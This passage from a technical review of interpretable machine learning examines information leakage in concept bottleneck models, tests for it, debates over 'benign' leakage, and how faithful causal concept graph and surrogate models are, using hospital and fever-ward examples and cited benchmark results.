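In the simplest case, the explicit guarantee requires every correlation between learned variables to be smaller in magnitude than 1/14, or about 0.07. If kidney function falls by 0.5 for each unit of inflammation and both noise terms have variance 1, the correlation is −0.45, so the theorem would not cover the hospital model. The guarantee can also require many labels. For two concepts with correlations no larger than 1/28 and labelling noise as large as the signal, a 95% guarantee requires about 180,000 labelled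 cases, or about 1,800 if the noise is a tenth as large. The method may need far fewer in practice, and Fokkema and colleagues report good results with few labels, even when the learned variables were still partly mixed.

Concept bottleneck models use labels from the start, which largely settles the order, scale and direction of the variables. But the meaning of each name then depends on what the labellers recorded. If a hospital's kidney labels come from a formula based on creatinine, the model will learn the formula's mistakes about muscular patients. Marconato and colleagues add that labels often come from general datasets, so they may not match what the model's user means by the same word.

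An encoder trained on accurate labels can also learn to rely on something that merely accompanies the concept. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a model trained on pictures from Switzerland, which might associate "cow" with mountains. It could score well on more Swiss pictures and fail on pictures from elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues warn that a variable can match its labels and still carry information about other concepts, a form of leakage.

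More labels of the same kind would not fix this. In patients who have never had dialysis, waste products in the blood rise as kidney function falls, so a column that measures only the waste could reproduce the kidney labels well. Labelled cases from before and after dialysis would expose the mistake, because dialysis lowers the waste products without changing kidney function.

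## Whether the prediction depends only on the named variables

A named variable can match every label that doctors check and still pass the prediction head information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose a model scores "fever" between 0 and 1, and its explanation reports "fever present" for any score above 0.5. Every patient on a ward has a fever. The encoder gives 0.6 to those who will recover and 0.9 to those who will die, and the head predicts death for any score above 0.75. The head is always right, but both groups get the same explanation, which can't account for the different predictions because every patient has a fever. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach the head would give every patient a 1, so the head would make the same prediction for all of them.

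Leakage occurs when the prediction depends on something in the input besides the named variables, which makes premise 3 false. It can occur even when the labels are correct, as in the ward example, where the rounded fever score is right for every patient.

### How information leaks

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train a concept bottleneck model. In independent training, the encoder learns the concept labels and the head learns to predict the outcome from the true labels, so neither adapts to the other. In sequential training, the head learns from the scores of a finished encoder. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

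$$\lambda L_c + L_y$$

where $L_c$ penalises wrong concepts, $L_y$ penalises wrong predictions and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Joint training can encourage the leak on the fever ward. Suppose half the patients die. With the usual logarithmic penalty, giving the survivors a score of 0.6 instead of 0.9 adds an average of 0.20 to $L_c$ but can reduce $L_y$ by up to 0.69. Setting $\lambda$ to 4 would discourage this leak, because the weighted increase in $L_c$ would outweigh the reduction in $L_y$. However, a sensitive enough head could predict just as well from scores of 0.88 and 0.90, which would add only about 0.01 to $L_c$. In a simulation by Parisini and colleagues, the outcome was positive if either of two concepts was present. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the outcome than like the concept.

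Leakage is more likely when concepts are missing. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the encoder detects any sign of spread in the biopsy, it can encode that information in the grade score. A doctor who then corrects the grade also erases this information, so the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade. Leakage is also more likely when the head is too simple. If risk depends on a combination of two concepts and the head can only add them up, the encoder can compute the combination and store it in one of the scores.

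Information about one concept can also leak into another concept's score. Inflammation and kidney function are correlated in patients, so their scores should be correlated too. But if the inflammation score follows creatinine more closely than real inflammation does, it carries extra information about the kidneys. A doctor who corrects the kidney score will leave that information in the inflammation score.

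Some designs let the encoder pass much more information to the head. A concept embedding model, for example, represents each concept by a vector of numbers, and the head reads the whole vector. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, trained one on pictures of fictional robots, with a list of concepts that did not cover every type of foot. Given the vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet, a separate program could tell with 99% accuracy whether the feet were pointed or flat. The model's own head made little use of this information because it was encoded differently from what the head had learned for familiar feet. So finding extra information in a concept's vector does not prove that the prediction depends on it.

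Information outside the named variables can affect the prediction most directly through a residual channel, which passes unlabelled numbers from the input to the prediction head alongside the concepts. Hybrid concept bottleneck models have one, as do the causally reliable models of De Felice and colleagues. This channel is visible in the design, so an explanation can mention it.

### Tests for leakage

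To run the rounding test, an auditor records the model's accuracy, replaces each concept score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, and runs the head again. The answers have not changed, so any loss of accuracy comes from whatever else the scores carried. Skirzyński and colleagues ran this test after noticing that correct information made some models worse. One model, whose concept labels came from CLIP, a program that matches images with text, fell from 71.9% to 53.6% accuracy when they replaced every uncertain concept with its true value. The models trained on automatic labels lost a similar amount of accuracy when given their own rounded answers, so the true values did not cause the loss.

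A drop after rounding can have causes other than leakage, though. A score of 0.6 may reflect the encoder's uncertainty about the fever, which rounding also discards. The head may also perform poorly on zeros and ones because it wasn't trained on them. Retraining it on rounded scores would fix that problem but wouldn't restore the information about uncertainty.

Replacing predicted concepts with true ones tests whether the head uses what the concepts mean. If it does, accuracy should rise. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports this test for two models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 143 concepts. Accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.3% for a hard model, whose head receives only zeros and ones, after 50 randomly chosen concepts were set to their true values. It fell from 86.7% to 77.8% for a label-free model, which learns continuous concept scores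 from CLIP.

Park's shuffling test starts earlier, with the training data. It takes three steps:

1. Shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a truck may get the labels of a frog. Leave the outcomes where they were.
2. Retrain the whole model.
3. Measure its accuracy on new images. A model that predicts only through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance.

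On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, the hard model scored 1.0%, and a model that represents correlations between concepts with a normal distribution scored 5.0%. The label-free model scored 65.3%, about the same as with its proper labels, so its accuracy doesn't indicate whether its concepts are meaningful. This test shows how much a design can leak when its concepts are useless, but a model with good labels may leak less.

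Parisini and colleagues also propose two scores, which Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use in a form equivalent to

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{I(s_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}, \qquad \text{ICL}_{ij} = \frac{I(s_i; s_j) - I(c_i; c_j)}{\sqrt{H(s_i)\,H(s_j)}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the true concept, $s_i$ is the model's score for it and $y$ is the outcome. Negative results count as zero. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is how much knowing $a$ tells us about $b$, and the entropy $H(a)$ is how uncertain we are about $a$ beforehand. Concept-task leakage (CTL) measures the extra information that a score has about the outcome, and inter-concept leakage (ICL) measures the extra information that two scores have about each other. On the fever ward, true fever has 0 bits of information about who will die, the score has 1 bit, and the outcome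 has an entropy of 1 bit. CTL is therefore $(1 - 0)/1 = 1$, the highest possible value. Rounding the score reduces CTL to 0.

Parisini and colleagues found that these scores were good predictors of how models respond to corrected concepts. Moreau and colleagues applied them to a model that sorts news articles with pictures into categories. The concepts that leaked the most information about the category were the ones the model detected badly, and concepts that leaked information about the category also tended to leak information about one another.

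Both scores compare only amounts of information, so a fever column that recorded something other than fever would still have a CTL of zero if it were equally informative about death. The scores can also miss information carried by a combination of columns. If a patient dies exactly when two columns differ, each column alone may be uninformative about the outcome, and both scores can be zero.

A model can also get a near-perfect leakage score by ignoring its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues tested an energy-based model that, until somebody corrects a concept, predicts the outcome from the same image encoding it uses to detect the concepts. Such a model would gain little from leaking information into the concept scores, because its prediction does not need to pass through them, so its CTL and ICL could both be close to zero. With concept labels from CLIP, the model was 83.8% accurate. Correcting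 at most one concept per robot forced it to use the concepts, and its accuracy fell to 66.2%. A low leakage score is good evidence for premise 3 only if the prediction goes through the concepts.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. An accurate model therefore needs some information to bypass the concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should aim to control this leakage.

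He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a hybrid model with residual channel $R$, these are roughly

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C), \qquad I(Y; \hat C_i \mid R, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

where $\hat C_i$ is the model's score for concept $i$ and $C_{-i}$ means all the concepts except number $i$. The first condition, sufficiency, is that the residual channel holds everything the input reveals about the outcome beyond the concepts. The second, localisation, is that whatever a concept adds to the prediction sits in that concept's own column, where a user can change it. To encourage both, he adds a term called $L_{\text{int}}$ to the training objective, which is the prediction loss after every concept has taken its true value.

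His main example uses CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, reduced to 22 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 extra columns reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without them. The hybrid recognised the concepts about equally well, and its predictions improved when he corrected them. He then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two heads. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 between two training runs of the independent model. Without $L_{\text{int}}$, the average fell to 2.0.

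Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how much the cost of a strict bottleneck depends on the list of concepts. AwA2 is a set of animal photographs, and the table gives accuracy before any corrections:

| Dataset | Concepts | No bottleneck | Hard bottleneck | Concepts and residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 71.8% |
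| CUB | 22 | 64.8% | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 92.9% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| AwA2 | 9 | 92.5% | 68.2% | 91.8% |

Preventing leakage barely lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is full, but lowers it by around 20 percentage points when the list is short, a loss few hospitals would accept. Missing concepts explain only part of this drop. Marcou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the true values of the 22 CUB concepts, and it was 84.9% accurate, so most of the hard model's errors on that list must come from misreading the concepts in the photographs. On AwA2, the same classifier was only 76.2% accurate with nine concepts, so the main limit there is the list.

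Faithfulness has a definition, even though much of the literature deserves Espinosa Zarlenga's complaint that claims about leakage and interpretability are impossible to test while nobody defines interpretability. An explanation that lists only the concepts is unfaithful if the prediction also depends on 500 other columns. The hybrid model must have been right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the independent model was wrong. Its five largest weights do not explain that difference, since they are nearly the same in both models, but many small weights on the extra columns can add up to a large effect.

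He also argues that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the prediction with the outcome. A hard model's head receives only the concept values, so those values and the head's weights fully explain its prediction, even a wrong one, but not the bird's actual species.

His point that partial explanations are useful is stronger. A hybrid model with a linear head adds up contributions from each column, so an explanation of a patient's risk score could list 1.2 points from fever and 2.0 from the residual channel. That explanation would be faithful as long as the fever column itself did not leak, but it would be unfaithful if it left out the 2.0. Including the 2.0 would show the doctor how much of the score is unexplained.

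### Correcting only some of the concepts

The defence of benign leakage relies heavily on corrections. If a doctor corrects a wrong concept and the prediction improves, the model seems to use the concept properly. Marcou and colleagues found that whether corrections help depends on how the model was trained. With 22 CUB concepts and a residual channel of 500 numbers, correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy of a model trained without $L_{\text{int}}$, but greatly improved the accuracy of the same design trained with it.

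However, $L_{\text{int}}$ only covers the case where someone has corrected every concept, and a doctor may correct only one or two. Suppose a risk score is the sum of inflammation and kidney damage, and both are really 2. The encoder estimates 1.5 and 2.5, so the errors cancel and the score is correct at 4. Correcting inflammation alone makes the score worse, raising it to 4.5, and correcting both brings it back to 4. A residual channel can make the score wrong even after every concept has been corrected. If it has learned to add 0.5 because the encoder usually underestimates inflammation, then correcting inflammation counts the missing 0.5 twice.

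*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that his two conditions, localisation and sufficiency, do not rule out harm from correcting a concept. For any concept error rate below one half, it constructs a case where localisation holds exactly, sufficiency falls short by an amount that shrinks to zero with the error rate, and correcting the concept increases the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof leaves open whether exact sufficiency would prevent the harm, but a trained model is unlikely to achieve it.

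They then trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 CUB concepts, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose above its starting value at any point along the way. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the loss, but 91.2% of the orders were harmful. They added a second term, $L_{\text{mono}}$, which penalises any single correction that increases the loss:

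$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\,\big]_+$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. This cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

The 91.2% figure makes the harm look larger than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the loss rises even slightly at one of its 50 steps. The largest rise along an order averaged 0.0054 with $L_{\text{int}}$ and 0.0004 with both terms. By comparison, correcting every concept in a model trained with neither term raised the loss by 0.0198. So training can make the harm small, and Espinosa Zarlenga is right that leakage need not make corrections useless. But the results are evidence against treating the fully corrected model as proof that leakage is benign, because the explanation also has to predict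 what happens when a user changes one concept. Harm was more common when the listed concepts explained less of the outcome, which is when he considers leakage most necessary.

Even if a model responded perfectly to corrected concept values, that would not establish premise 3. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no bottleneck, overwriting 22 chosen internal numbers with true concept values during training. The network learned to respond correctly to those numbers, but the other numbers in that layer could still influence the prediction.

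### Wrong concept estimates

A bottleneck can mislead by leaking or by estimating the concept wrongly. Suppose a yes-or-no fever column also marks patients in hot rooms as feverish, and room temperature has nothing to do with who dies. The column is wrong about some patients, but it gives the head no extra information about the outcome. On the ward at the start of this section, the fever column is right about everyone but leaks. A doctor with a thermometer could catch the wrong labels in the first case but not the leak on the ward, where every label is correct.

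Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* for bottlenecks that researchers add to a trained network. A post-hoc bottleneck leaves the network unchanged and learns a projection from its activations to concept scores, followed by a new head. The concept labels come from a different set of images or from a program such as CLIP. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a projection "faithful" if it estimates the concepts as well as possible on the images the model will be used on. This is narrower than a faithful explanation, which also requires that the prediction depend only on those concepts.

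The accuracy of the final prediction reveals little about such a bottleneck. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concepts with random combinations of the network's internal numbers, and given enough of them, the new head did about as well as with real concepts. The reason is simple algebra. If the network has two internal numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the random "concepts" are $s_1 = 2a_1 + a_2$ and $s_2 = a_1 - a_2$, then

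$$a_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{3}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{s_1 - 2s_2}{3}$$

The head can undo the combinations and predict as if there were no bottleneck. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proposes to make this harder by splitting the prediction into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own small set of concepts. With $m$ decision points, keeping the classes separable would take about $m$ times as many random concepts.

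To look past the head, Schmalwasser and colleagues used synthetic pictures of single objects in 36 classes, defined by shape, colour and texture. They compared the trained head with a fixed head that applies the correct rule for turning concepts into classes:

| How the projection learned its concepts | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
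| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With the trained head, none of the failures are visible. Random label errors did little damage because they average out in training, but systematic ones, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, make the projection learn the wrong concept. The 85% in the last row is less impressive than it looks because most concepts are absent from any one picture, and the detector had trouble recognising those that were present.

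### Latent variables without labels

Most of these tests need true concept values, which unlabelled latent variables don't have. Without those values, nobody can shuffle the labels or calculate $I(c_i; y)$. Leakage also depends on what a variable is said to mean. "The risk depends on column 7" is true whatever column 7 contains, so leakage becomes a problem only when somebody names the column "kidney function".

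In the idealised theory, the blood panel is exactly $x = g(z)$ and $g$ is invertible, so everything in the panel is a function of the latent variables, and the only possible leakage is from one latent variable into another's column. A theorem guaranteeing that each variable is recovered separately rules that out too. Real panels also contain measurement noise and traces of things outside the model, such as the laboratory that processed the sample. Training the encoder jointly with the head rewards keeping any of this that helps to predict death. Training the encoder without the outcome and then freezing it removes that reward, although the head can still use whatever the encoder happened to pick up.

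A hospital could test a named column by measuring kidney function directly in some patients. If the column depends on kidney function alone, it should not help to predict death once the direct measurement is known. The score on the fever ward would fail this test, because it still predicts death among patients who all have a fever. The direct measurement has to be accurate. Otherwise, a column that depends only on kidney function could fail the test because it corrects for errors in the measurement. Replacing the column's value with another patient's (an interchange intervention) can show that the prediction uses the column, but it can't show what information the column contains.

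Whenever a hospital borrows a model, the estimates of the model's unlabelled variables may be wrong. A column that doctors correctly named kidney function in one hospital may measure something else in another with different machines. Schmalwasser and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the new data. They trained a classifier to tell two sets of pictures apart, and the better it did, the worse a projection learned on one set performed on the other, with a correlation above 0.9. The sign would be less specific for hospitals, because a classifier could also tell two hospitals apart by the age of their patients, and that difference may not make the column less accurate.

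## Models built to predict along a causal graph

In the hospital's predictor, overwriting the inflammation estimate left the kidney estimate unchanged, because the encoder computed both directly from the blood panel. A designer can avoid this by building the graph into the program. Suppose the encoder estimates inflammation as before, but the program then computes kidney function as

$$\hat z_2 = -0.5\,\hat z_1 + \hat u_2$$

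where $\hat u_2$ is another output of the encoder, standing for everything else that affects the kidneys. For the patient with inflammation of 2 and kidney function of −1.5, $\hat u_2$ is −0.5 and the risk score $\hat z_1 - 2\hat z_2$ is still 5. Overwriting inflammation with 1 now moves kidney function to −1 and the score to 3, which is where the drug took it. "Inflammation has damaged the kidneys" describes a step in this program, so premise 4 holds.

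Two research groups have built models of this kind with named concepts. In both, the counterpart of $\hat u_2$ is a long vector instead of a single number, and how faithful the explanation is depends heavily on how the model uses that vector.

### Causal Concept Graph Models

Dominici and colleagues wanted to trace each prediction back through a chain of named causes inside the model. Their Causal Concept Graph Model treats the outcome as one more concept, and makes a prediction in three steps:

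1. An encoder turns the input $x$ into a vector $u_i$ for each concept.
2. The model makes a first prediction of each concept, called its copy $v'_i$, from $u_i$ alone.
3. It makes the final prediction $v_i$ from $u_i$ and the copies of the concept's parents in the graph.

In probabilities, the steps are

$$p(u_i \mid x), \qquad p(v'_i \mid u_i), \qquad p(v_i \mid \text{copies of the parents of } v_i,\ u_i)$$

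The model uses copies because it learns the graph during training, and at first any concept may depend on any other. Loops in the graph would make the calculation intractable, but information that flows only from copies to final predictions can't loop. Once training has removed the loops from the graph, the program can pass each final prediction directly to its children, along chains of any length. Dominici and colleagues prove that this change preserves the conditional probabilities. The proof assumes that a concept and its copy always have the same value, which two learned predictors will only approximate.

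The graph is a matrix $A$ of edge weights. Its starting values reflect how uncertain one concept remains when another is known, and training drops edges whose weights fall below a threshold. It also adds the penalty

$$\operatorname{Tr}\Big[\big(I + \tfrac{\beta}{k}\,A\cdot A\big)^k\Big] - k$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $A \cdot A$ squares each entry of $A$. The diagonal of a power of this matrix adds up the paths that lead from a concept back to itself, so the penalty is zero only when the graph has no loops.

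Dominici and colleagues call the result "causally transparent by design". They say the graph is suitable for checking and controlling the model but not for understanding the data. The model was slightly less accurate than a black box. Averaged over all concepts and the outcome, its accuracy was 78.2% compared with 79.6% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and 93.3% compared with 94.9% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Seven corrections on CelebA also raised accuracy on the uncorrected variables by about 15 percentage points, whereas correcting one concept in an ordinary bottleneck leaves the other concepts unchanged.

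Two of the CelebA examples show why the graph shouldn't be taken as a discovery about faces. In one, the model predicts "wearing lipstick" from "attractive". In the other, setting "wearing lipstick" to true changes the prediction from "not attractive" to "attractive". A graph without loops can't produce both effects, so the examples probably come from different trained models, and each could be a faithful account of its own model.

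### Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models

De Felice and colleagues wanted the graph inside the model to match the world as well. They therefore settle the graph before training the predictor:

1. A language model proposes concepts that are relevant to the task. A filter removes names that are too long, too similar to one another or to the outcome, or too rare in the data, and a version of CLIP labels the training cases.
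2. A causal discovery algorithm searches for the graph that best fits the labels. It leaves an edge without a direction where the data can't settle one.
3. For each undirected edge, the language model receives relevant passages from retrieved documents and chooses between the two directions and no causal relationship. It answers ten times, and the most common answer wins.

Experts can replace any of these steps. In the experiments, only a chest X-ray dataset needed the first step, because the other datasets already had concept labels.

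The predictor then passes values from parents to children. An encoder $g$ produces a vector $u_i = g_i(x)$ for each concept, and the value of a concept with parents is a weighted sum:

$$V_i = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{parents of } i} \theta_{ij}\,V_j, \qquad \theta_i = r_i(u_i)$$

A hypernetwork $r_i$, a neural network that outputs the weights for another calculation, produces the weights $\theta_i$. The model computes concepts without parents directly from their own vectors. De Felice and colleagues argue that the linear form makes each step easy to interpret, and that weights that change from case to case let the model fit curved relationships, as a series of short straight lines can follow a curve.

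They claim better causal reliability with no loss of accuracy. The table shows their results on five simulated datasets with known graphs. Asia models lung disease, Sachs models proteins in human cells, and Hailfinder forecasts summer hail in Colorado. The last column comes from a separate test in which they reversed, added or removed edges until they had altered the graph by 100%.

| Dataset | True edges | Wrong edges, discovery alone | Wrong edges after checking | Accuracy, opaque network | Accuracy, causal model | Accuracy, corrupted graph |
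|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 3 | 1 | 71.0% | 71.4% | 70.2% |
| Sachs | 17 | 17 | 7 | 65.8% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| Insurance | 52 | 19 | 18 | 66.8% | 66.4% | 67.2% |
| Alarm | 46 | 13 | 10 | 62.8% | 62.5% | 61.4% |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 22 | 22 | 72.0% | 74.1% | 72.4% |

The causal model was slightly more accurate than the opaque network on the chest X-rays (80.5% against 80.0%) and slightly less accurate on a modified set of bird photographs (58.1% against 60.3%). The claim about accuracy is therefore well supported.

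The evidence on the graphs is more mixed. Checking by the language model made a large difference only on Sachs, where 7 edges were wrong with the retrieved documents and 12 without them. The documents apparently included the research paper that the Sachs network comes from, so this test is much easier than finding an unknown graph. A later version with GPT-5 reduced the number of wrong edges on Sachs to about 3. On Hailfinder, checking changed nothing, and there was one wrong edge for every three true ones.

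### Blocking a path

Both groups tested whether a user can stop one concept from influencing another. They measured this with the causal concept effect, which is the average change in a prediction when somebody switches a concept from absent to present:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid do(c = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid do(c = 0)]$$

De Felice and colleagues invented a hiring problem using the CelebA photographs. A film role calls for an actor with a pointy nose, but the hiring manager favours attractive people. An applicant counts as "qualified" if they are attractive or wear both heavy makeup and lipstick, and "should be hired" if they are qualified and have a pointy nose. Attractiveness therefore affects hiring only through the "qualified" label.

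One team measured the causal concept effect of "attractive" on "should be hired", then fixed the value of "qualified" and measured the effect again. In the causal model the effect fell to 0.0%. In an ordinary bottleneck with a linear head it rose from 12.3% to 21.9%, and in a model that represents correlations between concepts it fell from 30.9% to 14.8%. Dominici and colleagues ran a similar test on four datasets and reported the effect that remained as a share of the original effect. The share was 0% on all four datasets in their own model and 98% to 100% in ordinary bottlenecks.

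The zeros follow from the model's equations. The equation for "should be hired" contains "qualified" and "pointy nose" but not "attractive", so once "qualified" is fixed, changing "attractive" can't change the answer. In an ordinary bottleneck, "attractive" has its own weight in the prediction, which remains when another concept is fixed. The tests usefully confirm that the programs work as designed, but a different result would have meant a bug.

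The interventions also leave the photograph unchanged, so in the hiring test the entry for "attractive" changes but the face stays the same. By contrast, when Goyal and colleagues proposed the causal concept effect in 2019, they estimated it by generating new images in which the concept had changed. A hypernetwork sets the weights in the hiring equation from the photograph. If it had learned to give attractive faces a larger weight on "pointy nose", the model would still favour them, but the measured effect would still be 0.0%. Finding that bias would require changing the face while holding "qualified" fixed.

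### What the graph guarantees

If no directed path in the graph leads from one concept to another, changing the first inside the program cannot change the second. A user can verify this from the graph without running any cases. This is an advantage over an ordinary network for an auditor who wants to know whether an entry for gender can affect a loan decision.

It does not follow that the outcome depends on the input only through the concepts in the graph. Suppose risk has one parent, kidney damage, and two patients both have kidney damage of 2. Their blood samples went to different laboratories, and the hypernetwork has learned to recognise each laboratory's machines. It gives the first patient a weight of 3 and the second a weight of −2:

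$$3 \times 2 = 6, \qquad -2 \times 2 = -4$$

Both explanations show a single arrow from kidney damage to risk. Neither shows the laboratory, which caused the entire difference between the two scores.

De Felice and colleagues prove that the model can approximate any function of the input, whatever the graph. The main step of the proof is the one in the example. When a concept has one parent, the hypernetwork can output a weight that turns the parent's value into any answer, and when there are several parents, it can set all but one of the weights to zero. They present this as a strength, since a mistaken graph need not make the model inaccurate. But it also means that accuracy is no evidence for the graph. In the table, corrupting the graph lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points, and usually by less than the measurement uncertainty.

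Another of their experiments suggests how much information can bypass the named concepts. They reduced the Asia dataset to two variables, smoking and shortness of breath, and had the models predict shortness of breath. An ordinary bottleneck with a linear head, which had to rely on smoking, was 56.0% accurate. The causal model reached 70.8%, almost the same as the opaque network's 71.0%. De Felice and colleagues attribute this to "residual information from the input" that passes through the vectors $u_i$. An explanation that mentions only smoking leaves out whatever produced the extra 15 points.

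Weights that vary by case can also have the wrong sign. In De Felice and colleagues' worked example from the full Asia dataset, a patient has lung cancer, and the variable for "tuberculosis or lung cancer" has a strong negative weight on shortness of breath, so the model predicts that the patient is not short of breath. In the network that generated the data, these diseases make shortness of breath more likely. The arrow is correct and the explanation is faithful to the calculation, but a doctor who used the model to ask what would happen without the cancer would get an answer in the wrong direction. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that they do not identify the true equations. They say that their approximation and the graph are together enough to compute reliable interventions, but this example is a reason to doubt that.

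In their test with coloured digits, colour affected the model's predictions even though the graph had no edge between colour and parity. The task was to say whether a digit was odd or even. During training every odd digit was green and every even digit was red or blue, and in the test images the colours were reversed. Causal discovery drew an edge between colour and parity, as the training data would suggest, and the language model correctly removed it. The model using the corrected graph still failed on the test images, as did all the others, because its encoder had learned to use the colour. When the researchers supplied the true digit, its accuracy on parity rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model, but a fixed rule from digits to parity would have reached 100%. The remaining errors probably arose because the weights still depended on the coloured picture.

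The design of Dominici and colleagues has a similar opening. A parent concept passes its children a vector instead of a single number:

$$v'_j\,c_j^{+} + (1 - v'_j)\,c_j^{-}$$

The encoder computes both $c_j^{+}$, which stands for "present", and $c_j^{-}$, which stands for "absent", from the input. If a doctor sets inflammation to "present" for two patients, the kidney predictor receives $c_j^{+}$ for both, but the two vectors can differ in ways that have nothing to do with inflammation. Each child also receives its own vector $u_i$, which can act much like a residual channel.

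So premise 4 can hold while premise 3 fails. A user can faithfully say less about the causally reliable model than its graph suggests. They can say that for this patient, with the weights the network produced for this blood panel, raising kidney damage by one unit raises the score by three. To predict the model's output for the next patient, they would have to understand the hypernetwork.

### Surrogates with a causal graph

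A surrogate is a second model that explains the original predictor without changing it. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024), from the fraud detection company Feedzai, describes one such model. The surrogate receives the same input as the black-box predictor and learns to predict both a set of named concepts and the black box's score. It passes values along a causal graph, which comes from experts or a causal discovery algorithm, and the score is always the final node.

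The commercial appeal is that the explanation does not reduce accuracy. On a private dataset of online purchases, the black-box model caught 63.4% of frauds while wrongly flagging 5% of legitimate transactions. A concept bottleneck trained to predict and explain at the same time caught only 47.5%.

Moreira and colleagues define fidelity as one minus the average absolute difference between the surrogate's score and the black box's:

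| Explainer | Warblers in bird photographs | Fraudulent purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph, same weights for every case | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| Causal graph, weights set for each case | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Concept bottleneck trained as a surrogate | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Plain network with no concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |

These numbers are less impressive than they look. About 13% of the photographs show warblers, so a surrogate that gave every picture a score of zero would have a fidelity of about 87%, if the black box's average score matches that share. Moreira and colleagues point out a further problem with the best row. When the weights vary by case, the network that sets them receives the black box's score as an input, so it could copy the score exactly by choosing a suitable weight, as in the laboratory example, even if the concepts were irrelevant. The fidelity of the version with constant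 weights is more informative, and it is only slightly higher than that of a surrogate bottleneck with no arrows between concepts.

Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity may not reproduce the original model's reasoning, because two models can agree on every prediction and reach their answers differently. Dominici and colleagues make this objection to surrogates in general. The surrogate's graph describes how the surrogate computes its scores, which may not be how the original model does. The surrogate's concept attributions also make little use of the graph. Moreira and colleagues describe calculating them by changing one concept and holding all the others fixed, which leaves out any effect that passes through another concept.

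*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) also builds a separate explanation model, for classifiers of CelebA photographs. The model's graph comes mainly from dependences in the data, and a language model or the designer chooses the directions of the arrows. The paper warns that the chosen structure "determines how explanations should be interpreted". Two designers who choose different directions could therefore explain the same classifier differently without either having examined its internal workings.

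### Fixed mechanisms

The obvious remedy for weights that change with every case is to fix them. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, do this by turning a known causal graph into a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that computes exact probabilities. Its parameters $w$ are the same for every input. A neural network with parameters $\theta$ estimates each attribute $a_k$ from the input, and the circuit supplies the probability of the outcome given the attributes:

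$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{a} P_w(Y \mid a)\,\prod_{k} P_\theta(a_k \mid X)$$

This design has no residual channel, and its neural network learns only from attribute labels, so training does not reward it for encoding extra information about the outcome. Premise 3 is therefore much better supported than in the two earlier designs. But the formula multiplies separate estimates of the attributes, so an ordinary prediction does not use the arrows between attributes. Premise 4 fails as a result, as it did in the hospital's original predictor.

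The arrows matter once somebody corrects an attribute. The model then combines two distributions over the attributes, both with the corrected value in place:

$$\tilde P(a \mid X) \;\propto\; P_\theta^{do}(a \mid X)^{1-\alpha}\; P_w^{do}(a)^{\alpha}$$

The first comes from the neural network, which uses this patient's data without following the arrows. The second comes from the circuit, which follows the arrows but uses only information about patients in general. Suppose a doctor corrects inflammation to "high". The neural network gives a 20% probability of kidney damage, and the circuit gives 60% for patients with high inflammation. The combined probability is 38% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 56% with $\alpha = 0.9$.

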